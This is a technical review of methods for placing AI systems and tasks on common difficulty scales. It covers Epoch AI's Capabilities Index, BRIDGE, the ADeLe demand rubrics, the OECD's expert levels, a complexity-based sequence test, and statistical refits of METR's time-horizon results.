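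Uncertainty about the anchors carries over into every other system's interval. If the raw gap between Sonnet and GPT-5 were 5% larger than estimated, and all the other abilities were right, a system at 140 would drop to 139.5 and one at 170 to 168.1. Such errors grow with distance from the anchors and move all the systems beyond GPT-5 in the same direction. Two of these systems can therefore have overlapping intervals even if one is ahead of the other in nearly every draw, so a proper comparison subtracts their values draw by draw.

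Epoch AI calls the choice of 130 and 150 arbitrary and says it may revisit that choice. It advises readers to ignore the absolute value of a score and compare the differences between scores.

### Missing results and new editions

A system's estimated ability can be far too high or too low when it has few scores. When Ho and colleagues relaxed their rule that a system needs scores on at least four benchmarks, most estimates barely changed, but more systems had implausibly high or low estimates. Epoch AI now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because a system could otherwise qualify with scores near 0% or 100%, which give little information about its ability.

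Every new result can also change old values, as system S did in the example above. Epoch AI warns that a system's ECI may shift slightly even if its own data have not changed. Ho and colleagues fitted their model once to data from 2023 onwards, and once with about 100 older scores added. The last two columns show their values rescaled so that GPT-4 is at 0 and GPT-5 is at 100.

| AI system | Data from 2023 | Older data added | Two anchors, data from 2023 | Two anchors, older data added |
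|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 1.62 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 1.76 | 16 | 14 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 2.08 | 47 | 46 |
| o1 | 2.28 | 2.26 | 65 | 65 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 2.48 | 87 | 87 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 2.61 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-5 lost 0.04 units and GPT-4 gained 0.02, so the gap between them shrank by about 6%. Almost all of this came from a change in the scale's unit. When two systems serve as anchors, most of the others keep their values. This is a practical advantage of the ECI's anchors over a single benchmark. But anchors can correct only a shift or stretch of the whole scale. If new data show that one system is weaker than it seemed, its value will still change.

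The choice of benchmarks can affect the estimates more than a hundred old scores do. When the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added human results to the same framework and dropped eight benchmarks, it got 2.81 for GPT-5. Raw values from different editions therefore shouldn't be subtracted from each other.

### One number for many skills

AI systems with the same overall ability can have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude systems did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which involves repairing software, and worse on GeoBench, which requires interpreting images. Google's Gemini systems showed the opposite pattern. Still, a single number for overall ability predicts scores fairly well, explaining an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

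A specialised system that links two benchmarks can also distort the values of other systems. Suppose that system Q in the first version of the example, with both slopes at 1, is unusually good at coding for its ability and scores 40% on the coding benchmark instead of 27%. The benchmark now looks easier, and R, which scored 50% on it, appears only 0.4 units above Q. As a result, R's lead over P falls from 2 units to 1.4. With hundreds of linking systems, such errors partly cancel, unless most of the systems linking two fields share the same strengths.

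What counts as general ability also depends on which benchmarks are in the collection. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. Their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for particular fields, and explains that a system could have a mathematics index of 160 and a general ECI of 155. Separate indices can show that a system is stronger in some fields than in others, but they don't determine how much each field should count in the general index.

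Developers could inflate their systems' scores by training for well-known benchmarks. To check for this, Ho and colleagues compared abilities estimated from benchmarks that leading developers report with abilities estimated from benchmarks they don't. The estimates from the first set were 0.12 units higher on average, a difference that random splits of the benchmarks could easily have produced. With only nine or ten benchmarks in each set, the test could have missed a real effect of that size, equivalent to two to three months of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues measured.

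### Precision near a benchmark's difficulty

A benchmark separates AI systems best when their scores are near the middle. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 ECI points, but different slopes. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so a system's expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 ECI points. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, so the same rise takes about 35 points.

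Combining these slopes with the formula for the noise gives a rough standard error for an ECI based on one score. It is 2s / (a × √(m(1 − m))), where a is the slope. With s at 10 percentage points for both benchmarks, the errors in ECI points are:

| True ECI | Error from ARC-AGI | Error from WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| 145.4 | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| 160 | 4.6 | 5.9 |
| 170 | 12.7 | 7.6 |

The steep benchmark is much more precise for systems whose ability is near its difficulty, but it is almost useless for systems at 170 or above, which all score over 99%. The strongest AI systems are therefore the hardest to place on the scale until harder benchmarks are available.

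New benchmarks have the opposite problem, since most systems score close to zero on them. Suppose two systems with abilities of 2.0 and 2.5 on the original scale score 2% and 4%. The curve through these points has a slope of 1.4 and puts the benchmark's difficulty at 4.7. If the second system had scored 6%, the slope would be 2.3 and the difficulty 3.7. Raising one score by two percentage points lowers the estimated difficulty by a full unit, nearly the difference in ability between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

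### Human scores on the same scale

An ECI score can be converted to a time horizon, which helps because a score such as 150 doesn't describe what an AI system can do. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating ability to the logarithm of METR's time horizon on about 60% of the systems that had both values, and tested it on the rest. The line explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. For GPT-5, it gives about three hours, against METR's 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to Epoch AI, a doubling of the time horizon corresponded to roughly 5 ECI points when the index was launched. Both measures rise with release date and would correlate strongly even if they measured quite different skills, which weakens the close fit as evidence that they measure the same ones.

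The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to place people on the scale directly. It collected published human scores on the benchmarks, sorted them into groups by expertise, and entered each group in the data as if it were another AI system. The resulting values are in the original units, and this version of the fit puts GPT-5 at 2.81.

| Human group | Estimated ability | Published scores behind it |
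|---|---|---|
| Average Human | 0.55 | MMLU 34.5%, ScienceQA 88.4%, TriviaQA 79.7% |
| Skilled Generalist | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond 21.9%, GSM8K 96.8%, MATH 40%, OSWorld 72.4% |
| Domain Expert | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond 81.2% and 69.7%, MMLU 89.8% |
| Committee of Domain Experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 79.6% |
| Top Performer | 4.53 | GeoBench 90%, MATH 90% |

On these numbers, Gemini 2.5 Pro equals a domain expert, and the best AI systems passed that level in 2025. But the numbers are based on very little data. The 40% on MATH comes from one doctoral student in computer science, and the 90% from one winner of three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. MMLU's creators estimated the expert score of 89.8% instead of measuring it. Two samples of experts differed by 11.5 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. On a benchmark with a slope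 of 2, that difference corresponds to 0.31 units, more than the gap between domain experts and GPT-5. The value for top performers is based on two scores, one from GeoBench, where the single-ability model predicts AI scores badly.

The ordering of the groups also depends on which benchmarks are included. The Lab removed eight of the 38 because they test things like common sense, which are easy for people but have been hard for AI systems. With all 38 included, average people ranked above both skilled generalists and domain experts. Average people had mostly taken the common-sense tests, and their high scores were treated as evidence of great ability because AI systems had done poorly on those tests. The generalists had mostly taken difficult science tests. When the Lab filled the gaps with guessed scores, most of the expert groups moved back above average people, but average people still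 ranked too high.

The linking problem arises again here, because different groups took different tests and hardly anything links them. The model had to compare the groups through AI systems, whose strengths and weaknesses are unlike any person's. The sensible order in the table comes from benchmarks selected because human and AI difficulty roughly agree on them, so it can't confirm that the scale suits people. At most, the values compare the groups and AI systems on closed technical questions. The Lab warns that reaching the expert level doesn't mean an AI system can replace an expert at work.

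### Predicting human time from AI results

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimates the difficulty of individual tasks and converts it to human working time. Its data combine METR's 170 timed tasks with software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, machine learning competitions from MLE-bench, office work from GDPval and security puzzles from Cybench. The data cover 51% of all pairs of AI system and task, with a single success or failure recorded for each. Where METR had run a system several times on a task, the pair counted as a success if at least half of the runs succeeded.

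They used these results to estimate a difficulty and slope for every task and an ability for every AI system. They then fitted a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time on METR's tasks. The line explains 81% of the variation, and each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the human time by 2.26. If a task that nobody has timed is three units harder than a 10-minute task, the line predicts about 115 minutes.

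An 81% fit still allows large errors on single tasks, because METR's times range from one second to 30 hours. If the natural logarithms of those times have a standard deviation of 3, which is plausible for such a range, the predictions typically miss by a factor of 3.7. The line is much better at distinguishing tasks that take a few minutes from those that take several hours than at distinguishing one-hour tasks from two-hour tasks.

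Liu and colleagues checked their predictions against human times from outside METR's data, using the time the first team took to solve each Cybench puzzle in a competition. They report that 92.3% of the predictions were between half and twice the actual time, and that the predictions did better than those of two language models that estimated times from the task descriptions. But the predictions explained only 45% of the variation in the times, which suggests that the times didn't vary much. The check also excluded every puzzle that no AI system had solved, so it can't show whether the method works on tasks that current AI can't solve. On SWE-bench Verified, tasks with longer predicted times tended to be in longer time categories, but those categories were annotators' estimates, and METR's timings had shown that such estimates can be far off.

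Values for single tasks also require enough AI systems to have attempted each one. *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) calibrated the 1,985 questions in CAPLADDER on only twelve respondents (six open AI systems, each at two temperature settings) and used the results only to sort the questions into easy, medium and hard. In a test on artificial data with a similar number of respondents, the estimates ranked the questions well by difficulty (a rank correlation of about 0.93) but poorly by slope (about 0.60). This is accurate enough for coarse bands but not for values of single questions.

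BRIDGE has many more respondents. To test how much missing results affect it, Liu and colleagues deleted half of the results at random, and the new difficulties still had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the original ones. However, the results that BRIDGE actually lacks are not missing at random. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 have no results on METR's tasks in these data, so only older systems connect them to the tasks with human times.

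Liu and colleagues rank Claude Opus 4.5 above Gemini 3 Pro, while Epoch AI ranked Gemini first. Liu and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the choice of benchmarks. That is likely, because Claude Opus 4.5 has results only on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark on which Claude systems tend to do better than their general ability would predict.

BRIDGE also finds that the time horizon of the best AI systems doubles about every six months, and describes this as independent validation of METR's trend. The validation is only partly independent because, although most of the AI results are new, BRIDGE uses METR's timings to convert difficulty to minutes, so it inherits any error that METR's baseliners share. The estimates of the horizon itself also differ more than the growth rates do. BRIDGE puts the best system's horizon at roughly two hours, whereas METR estimates 4 hours and 49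 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, although METR's interval for that estimate includes both figures.

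## Rating difficulty from the task itself

Epoch AI and BRIDGE can't rate a task's difficulty until AI systems have attempted it. If every system fails, the results show only that the task is harder than those the systems can do. Other researchers rate difficulty in advance from the task's wording or the rule that generates its answer.

The most developed of these methods is ADeLe (annotated demand levels). In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks and gave them to 15 language models. The paper appeared in *Nature* a year after a preprint with the same title (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025).

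### Eighteen demands on a scale from 0 to 5

ADeLe has 18 rubrics, which are written instructions for rating how much of something a question demands. Eleven concern abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other minds, and five concern fields of knowledge. The last two cover features that make a question harder without requiring more ability. "Atypicality" is how unlikely the question is to have appeared on the internet or in textbooks, where an AI system could have memorised it. "Volume" rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. Volume matters because longer questions allow more mistakes. A system that gets each simple sum right 95% of the time will get all ten sums in a question right only 60% of the time. A nineteenth number is the chance that a guess fails, which is 75% for a question with four options.

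Each rubric describes levels 0 (no demand) to 5+ and gives three examples of each level. In one well-known puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the reader has to realise that Sally will look for it where she left it. This puzzle might be level 4 on the rubric for understanding other minds and level 0 on the one for quantitative reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues wanted the share of people who can answer to fall tenfold with each level. About one person in ten should succeed at level 2, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. Formally, the level is the l at which a random sample of 10^l people has a 95% chance of including someone who answers correctly. They ask for the highest such l, but a larger sample only raises the chance, so they must mean the lowest. They derived the factor of ten from the knowledge rubrics, whose levels roughly follow the stages of education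 from primary school to graduate study, and applied it to the other rubrics as a rule of thumb.

### A language model as the rater

Human raters needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one rubric. At that speed, the 289,944 ratings in ADeLe would have taken about 2,900 to 5,800 hours. Zhou and colleagues therefore had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate the questions, one question and one rubric at a time.

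To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the authors rated 50 questions per rubric, with three of them rating each question. They settled larger disagreements by discussion and smaller ones by majority vote. They measured agreement with r_WG, which is 1 when ratings are identical and 0 when they vary as much as random ones. Agreement among the five averaged 0.83 before discussion, and GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86.

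These values look more precise than they are. With six levels, an r_WG of 0.86 between two raters means that their ratings typically differ by about 0.9 of a level. The index also depends little on whether a rater distinguishes easier questions from harder ones. If the consensus put equal numbers of questions at levels 2, 3 and 4, a rater who gave every question a 3 would score 0.89. A rank correlation would reveal this problem. The preprint describes the figures for GPT-4o as rank correlations in one passage and as r_WG in another, while the *Nature* version gives only r_WG.

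GPT-4o also had to rate questions it couldn't answer. It got only 34% right on OmniMath, a set of olympiad mathematics problems. The human raters had the same difficulty with questions outside their expertise. They were also the paper's authors, so it is unclear whether outsiders would read the rubrics the same way.

In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues reply that the levels have no ground truth and that humans are not the gold standard. They argue that ratings are also supported when they predict which questions AI systems will get right. They also tested two other models as raters. DeepSeek-V3, whose weights anyone can download, agreed with the human consensus almost as well as GPT-4o (0.83), and its ratings predicted success about as well. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.74, and its ratings predicted success somewhat worse. The method therefore doesn't depend on GPT-4o, but language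 models trained on similar text could share mistakes.

GPT-4o was also one of the 15 systems tested, and the ratings predicted its successes better than those of any other system. This may be because Zhou and colleagues had removed the roughly 12% of questions where two automatic graders couldn't agree with confidence on whether GPT-4o's answer was right. That explanation is likelier than GPT-4o having rated as hard whatever it found hard itself, because two prediction methods that didn't use the ratings also did best on GPT-4o.

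### From a success curve to an ability

A system gets a separate ability on each of the 18 dimensions. For Llama-3.1-405B and knowledge of natural sciences, the procedure is:

1. Keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher than the demand for scientific knowledge. This leaves 3,785 of the 16,108.
2. Calculate the success rate at each level.
3. Fit a logistic curve to these rates. Levels count equally unless they have fewer than 100 questions. An artificial point with zero success at level 20 gets half of the total weight, which forces the curve to fall.
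4. Find the level at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, which is 4.3.

The result uses no other system's answers, so adding new systems can't change it. Zhou and colleagues consider this a major advantage over item response theory, and the ADeLe Team makes the same case against the ECI in a technical blog post. If all the systems in a collection have an ability, or all lack it, their scores won't differ because of it, and a statistical method that relies on differences won't detect it. The team notes that one study of language models found three underlying abilities while another found only one. It attributes such conflicts to changing collections of systems and a narrow choice of benchmarks.

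Zhou and colleagues claim that the abilities don't depend on the mix of questions either. They imagine repeating the level-5 science questions 500 times. Llama's average score would fall from 62% to below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and therefore its ability, would stay the same.

That example leaves the mix of questions within each level unchanged. Suppose a system solves 80% of level-4 science questions that need little reasoning and 30% of those that need level-4 reasoning. If the battery has equal numbers of both, the success rate at level 4 is 55%, which suggests an ability slightly above 4. If three quarters of the questions need level-4 reasoning, the rate is 42.5% and the ability falls below 4. Adding a new rubric can have a similar effect, because the first step then removes every question on which the new demand is highest. ADeLe's ability scores therefore don't depend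 on other AI systems, but they do depend partly on the choice of questions and rubrics.

The scale also has too few difficult questions. The best systems still solved many questions at level 5, and some ability estimates were above 5. These estimates are extrapolations and depend heavily on the artificial point at level 20.

### Predicting success on new tasks

For each AI system, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest (a collection of decision trees) that used the 18 demand ratings and the guessing number to estimate the system's chance of success on a question. They compared it with a random forest that used a numerical summary of the question's words, and with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that they had trained on the full text of the questions. They scored each predictor by how often it gave a higher chance to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, so random guessing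 would score 0.5.

On new questions from familiar tasks, the ratings and the trained Llama both averaged 0.84. When Zhou and colleagues left whole tasks out of the training data, the ratings scored 0.81, Llama 0.79 and the word summary 0.74. The ratings had a larger advantage in the accuracy of their probabilities, which were off by about 2 percentage points on average, compared with 7.5 for Llama. Once GPT-4o had rated the questions, training took about four seconds per system, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for Llama.

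The ratings can also explain why a model's scores vary so much across benchmarks that all supposedly test reasoning. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on OlymMATH Easy, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard. GSM8K requires little reasoning, while OlymMATH Hard requires a great deal. GPQA requires less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but much more knowledge of the natural and applied sciences.

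The good predictions support ADeLe as an ordinal scale, but they don't show whether its levels are evenly spaced. A decision tree only checks whether a rating is above or below some threshold. If every 4 became a 40 and every 5 a 500, the trees would divide the questions in the same way and make the same predictions. The results also don't show that all 18 dimensions are necessary, since six predicted almost as well in the preprint.

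Accuracy fell to 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks, with the largest drops for reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the training data and a shortage of very hard questions. The rubrics may also omit something that makes those benchmarks hard for AI, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The rubrics do leave out images and robotics, and they cover navigation only in part. The battery also has few tasks in which an AI system has to act and adapt over many steps.

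Zhou and colleagues reply that the list of rubrics is provisional and that others can extend it. They chose dimensions that people can tell apart in principle, even if current AI systems don't differ on them. For example, reasoning rubrics might not have separated systems well before 2025, but they became informative once developers trained models to reason at length. This is a sensible way to prepare for future abilities, but it can't reveal a source of difficulty that nobody has described. Methods that infer difficulty from AI results can still show that a task with such a source is hard, even if they don't show why.

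### Tying levels to the world population

Zhou and colleagues left it to later work to check whether one person in ten really succeeds at level 2 and one in 100 at level 3. Romero and colleagues, several of whom also worked on ADeLe, tried to do so with published human results. They used text-only questions from five sources:

- PISA 2009, an international test of 15-year-olds (64 questions)
- TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science for younger pupils
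- ICAR, an open collection of reasoning tests (25 questions)
- the UK Biobank reasoning test, which has 13 questions and a two-minute limit
- ReliabilityBench, a set of 401 questions with human success rates.

The people who took these tests aren't a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues asked a language model to estimate what share of the world's population would answer each question correctly. They gave it the question and its answer, the test takers' success rate, and descriptions of both the test takers and the world's population. If 40% of 15-year-olds solve an algebra problem, for instance, the model has to estimate how many adults still could, allowing for differences in schooling, forgetting and ill health in old age.

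Nobody knows the true success rate for the whole world, so Romero and colleagues tested the method on a smaller population. They gave five language models the success rate of one group, such as women or younger people, and asked for the rate of everyone who took the test. On ICAR, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 points if the group's own rate were used for everyone. On TIMSS, the estimates were off by 12 to 16 points. Their correlation with the true rates was only 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the groups' own rates, so on this measure the models made the estimates worse. Romero and colleagues found larger errors for culturally distant groups, but they expect better models and training data to close the gap.

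The step from a test sample to the world is much larger than either of these, so the calibration is tentative. For each dimension, Romero and colleagues fitted a line relating the logarithm of the estimated success rate to the ADeLe level. The slope gives a base, which is the factor by which the share of people who succeed falls with each level. ADeLe assumes a base of 10 for every dimension.

| Dimension | Estimated base | People who succeed at level 2 for each one who succeeds at level 4 |
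|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | about 1,000 |
| Attention | 17 | about 290 |
| *ADeLe's assumption* | *10* | *100* |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | about 45 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | about 26 |
| Comprehension, spatial reasoning | about 1 | about 1 |

If these estimates are roughly right, far fewer people can meet a level-4 demand for attention than a level-4 demand for knowledge, so an AI system with an ability of 4 on both isn't equally impressive on both. For understanding other minds, the higher levels appeared easier than the lower ones, probably because there were too few questions. Romero and colleagues propose moving some levels up or down, but consider bases between 3 and 10 close enough to leave alone. That range is generous, because over four levels a base of 5.1 gives a fall by a factor of about 680, instead of the 10,000 that a base of 10 gives.

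Guessing on multiple-choice tests may partly explain the lowest bases. If a question has four options, about a quarter of the people who guess will get it right. Unless the calculation corrects for guessing, the success rate on such a question can't fall to the one in 100 expected at level 3, however hard the question is. Errors in ratings like GPT-4o's would also flatten the line by mixing easy and hard questions within each level.

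Uneven spacing also undermines the claim that ADeLe has a ratio scale. Zhou and colleagues want level 6 to mean twice the demand of level 3, and suggest that doubling the demand halves the log-odds of success. But repeatedly halving positive log-odds never brings them to zero, so the success rate would never fall to 50% and no system would have a measurable ability. The tenfold rule would make ADeLe an interval scale at most, and Romero and colleagues' results suggest that its steps aren't yet equal across dimensions.

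### The OECD's expert-set levels

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a set of capability scales in June 2025. The whole measurement relies on judgement, with experts deciding which level AI has reached on each scale. As the ADeLe Team notes, the levels don't come from experimental results. ADeLe also relies on judgement for its rubrics and ratings, but it then determines a system's ability from its answers. Those answers can show that a rubric is poor, because the success curve will be flat if a supposedly harder level is no harder for any system.

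The OECD's approach lets experts assess an ability for which no good test exists and consider evidence that doesn't fit into a table of scores. But there are no success rates to refit, so its ratings can't be reanalysed the way METR's data can. The natural check would be to compare the levels with those from a second panel, though even close agreement could reflect shared assumptions about AI. The ADeLe Team considers its own approach more robust, but accepts that the OECD's is simpler and can complement it, especially for policymakers.

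### Difficulty measured in bits

*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) introduced the C-test ONE, which calculates each item's difficulty instead of relying on ratings. The test's creator, José Hernández-Orallo, also co-authored ADeLe. Each item is a sequence to continue, such as "William I, William II, Henry I", which lists the kings of England. Harder items combine several facts and operations.

Difficulty comes from Levin's Kt, a measure of complexity from theoretical computer science. It depends on how long a hint a reference machine needs to continue the sequence, and how much work the machine does after reading it. The reference machine here is a small language model, and the hint is ordinary text. Its length in bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the hint after seeing the sequence. The formula is

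difficulty = length of the hint in bits + log₂(number of tokens the model processes)

where tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Suppose the best hint has a probability of one in about a million (2^−20), and the model then needs 512 tokens to reach the answer. The hint contributes 20 bits and the work contributes 9, so the difficulty is 29 bits. Someone who tried hints in order of probability would need up to about 2^29 steps to find the answer, and each further bit doubles that search. If the model can continue the sequence without a hint, only the second term remains.

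The item writer starts with the rule, so the answer is known even if no one can solve the item. But a sequence may fit several rules. After "a, b, b, c, c", the next letter is c if the nth letter appears n times, and d if every letter after a appears twice. The test keeps such an item only if showing more terms makes every rival rule clearly more complicated than the intended one. A language model generated 151 items, of which 107 gave consistent sequences. With Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, 71 had no serious rival rule. For 51 of these, a search found a hint that led Qwen3-14B to the right continuation.

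Hernández-Orallo gave these 51 items to twelve AI systems. Difficulty in bits had a rank correlation of −0.79 with average success. The length of the hint alone gave −0.78, so the amount of work hardly mattered. For single systems, the correlation between difficulty in bits and success ranged from −0.37 to −0.75. The systems' abilities had a correlation of 0.76 with the ECI, but only ten systems had both values, so the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.25 to 0.94.

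The C-test can produce items beyond the reach of current AI. The strongest system tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, has a fitted success rate of one third at 190 bits, and the hardest item has a difficulty of 380 bits. A better system could therefore be measured on the items in between, although there are few. No people took the test, so it doesn't show where human ability lies on the scale or whether these items exceed it. It does provide a measure that doesn't need a human who can solve the items.

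The values depend strongly on the reference machine, however, and the wide range above the best system appears with only one of the three machines. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, only 32 items passed every check. The hardest had a difficulty of 190 bits, well below the 283 bits at which GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate would fall to one third, so there is no range above the best system. With Phi-4, a model from another family, that range runs only from 178 to 187 bits.

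The calculated difficulty is also an upper limit, because it uses the shortest hint that a search found. A better search could find a shorter hint and greatly lower the rating of a 380-bit item. This problem is probably worst for the hardest items, where no AI system's success has yet confirmed the estimate. The test so far contains only sequences, in English and mostly about Western culture. Hernández-Orallo proposes adding games and other interactive tasks next.

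## Refitting the time-horizon data with other statistical models

METR publishes its analysis code and the results of its runs, so anyone can fit other statistical models to the same data. These refits show which time horizons depend on the choice of curve. Checking the statistics can also uncover mistakes, and METR found one in its own code.

### The penalty on steep curves

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a fault that had affected all its published horizons. METR (2026) described it later that month in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a research note by Alexander Barry. The regression should have maximised only the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability of the recorded results. Instead, the program maximised

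10 × (log-likelihood) − (slope)²

The second term penalises steep curves. Statisticians often add such a penalty, called regularization, to keep a fit from following noise in the data. This one pulled every slope towards zero, where a task's length would make no difference to success. Barry sees no good reason to pull slopes in that direction.

Suppose a strong system's results fix its success rate on 4-hour tasks at 73%, which is log-odds of 1. If the log-odds fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, they reach zero, which is 50% success, at 12.7 hours. If the penalty flattens the slope to 0.5, they reach zero at 16 hours, so the fault makes the 50% horizon about a quarter longer. The 80% horizon shrinks from 2.6 hours to 2.3. For a weak system, most tasks are longer than its horizon, so the data fix the curve at a point beyond the horizon, and flattening the curve shortens it.

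The correction reduced the 50% horizons of recent AI systems by up to 20% and had less effect on those of earlier systems. The fault had raised the estimates for strong systems and lowered those for weak ones, so it had slightly exaggerated the growth in horizons. METR's program still contains the penalty, but it now multiplies the log-likelihood by 100,000 instead of 10, which makes the penalty negligible.

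### Other curves, tasks and task lengths

Barry then tested other choices in the analysis, mostly on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time (11 hours 59 minutes). Few tasks in the suite are long enough to show where it starts to fail, so its horizon depends on the assumed shape of the curve more than any other model's does.

The logistic curve predicts that a system with a horizon of many hours will almost never fail a task of a few minutes, but AI systems do sometimes fail such tasks. A failure where the curve gives a 99.9% chance of success lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, ten times as much as a failure where it gives 50%. These failures therefore flatten the fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When Barry changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9 despite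 the better results, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

Barry tried about ten alternatives to METR's curve. One multiplied all predicted success rates by 0.995, so that every task had at least a 0.5% predicted chance of failure. Others used curves with thicker tails or assumed no particular shape. The table shows how much these and other changes shifted the time horizons of recent systems.

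| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Another curve or fitting method | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
| Private tasks only | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly within 5–10% for others | Lower for most recent systems |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | 10–15% lower | Smaller change |
| Correction for noise in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower (0–60%) | Perhaps 20% higher (0–50%) |
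| No weights for task families, or no SWAA tasks | Under 10% either way | Under 10% either way |

To compare the curves, Barry left out one task family at a time and predicted each AI system's results on it. A logistic curve with a single slope for all systems gave the best predictions. The noise in METR's separate slopes apparently reduces accuracy more than the extra flexibility improves it. With the shared slope, Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of a little over eight hours, about 30% below METR's published value.

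The large effect of leaving out public tasks comes almost entirely from the five RE-Bench problems. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50% of its runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic, which develops both systems, told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks by METR found no sign that Claude Opus 4.6 had memorised them. Barry thinks the gains are probably real, because Claude Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation problems, which make up most of RE-Bench. But a handful of similar problems still added nearly five hours to its time horizon.

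Noise in the task lengths is harder to deal with. Barry estimates that 80% of single timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. Many of the longest recorded lengths are probably too high by chance, which inflates the horizons of the systems that complete those tasks.

Barry estimated the size of this effect with SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate). This method adds more noise to the task lengths, refits the curve to measure how the horizon changes, then extends that trend back to zero noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, the METR note reports a corrected horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the original. This implies that adding the same amount of noise again raised the horizon by about 56% on average. In individual simulations the effect ranged from no change to a 150% rise, so the correction is very uncertain.

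The correction also brings the curves closer together. The corrected horizon is 7 hours 51 minutes with the shared slope and 6 hours 49 minutes with a Weibull curve from survival analysis. On private tasks alone, the corrected values are all between 5 and 6 hours. An analyst could therefore defend almost any horizon from 5 to 12 hours for the same system and runs. Barry says that reasonable choices generally stay within METR's very wide confidence intervals, and considers task selection a bigger source of uncertainty than the statistics. For systems released before Claude Opus 4.5, noise in the task lengths hardly affected the 50% horizon.

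### An uneven conversion from human time to difficulty

Most of the curves Barry tried still give each doubling of human time equal weight along their central part. Nguyen and Fithian instead let the data determine how difficulty rises with human time. They used the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks, which belong to 79 families. Their baseline was the shared-slope logistic curve, which also outperformed METR's original method on all but one of their measures.

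Their first new model replaces the straight line with a flexible function f:

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here α is the AI system's ability, β is a slope shared by all systems and t is the task's human time. The function f is a monotone spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces that can be steep or flat but can't fall. All 26 systems share it. Barry had fitted a separate spline to each system without beating the baseline, and Nguyen and Fithian think sharing one spline makes the difference. One system has too few results to determine a flexible curve, but the combined results of 26 systems can show that tasks of certain lengths are easier or harder than the straight line implies.

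The second model also allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. It is an item-response model in which a task's difficulty is the sum of three parts:

difficulty = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

The family effect accounts for related tasks all being easier or harder than their length suggests, and the task effect accounts for differences in difficulty specific to one task. To predict success on a new one-hour task, the model averages over the difficulties such a task might have.

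Nguyen and Fithian tested the models on held-out data. They divided the 79 families into five groups, fitted each model to four groups, predicted the results in the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been left out once. Splitting by family matters because a model could otherwise learn a task's difficulty from a near copy of it.

They then rated the predictions with four scores. The log score penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and the Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result. The other two rate the 50% and 80% horizons directly. If a system's estimated 80% horizon is one hour, each failure on a shorter task adds a penalty of 0.8 points and each success on a longer task adds 0.2. Overestimating the horizon adds penalties for failures and underestimating it adds penalties for successes, so the expected total penalty is lowest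 at the true 80% horizon. Nguyen and Fithian calculated every score with three sets of weights, which count all tasks equally, count all task families equally, or use METR's compromise between the two.

This gives 12 measures, and both new models had better point estimates than the baseline on all of them. The 12 results are far from independent, because the measures are different ways of scoring the same predictions. The improvement also comes largely from AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era. For most individual systems, the difference is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and for the strongest ones, the new curves are nearly the same as the old ones. So we learn more from the refit about how to read the older part of METR's chart than about the latest AI systems.

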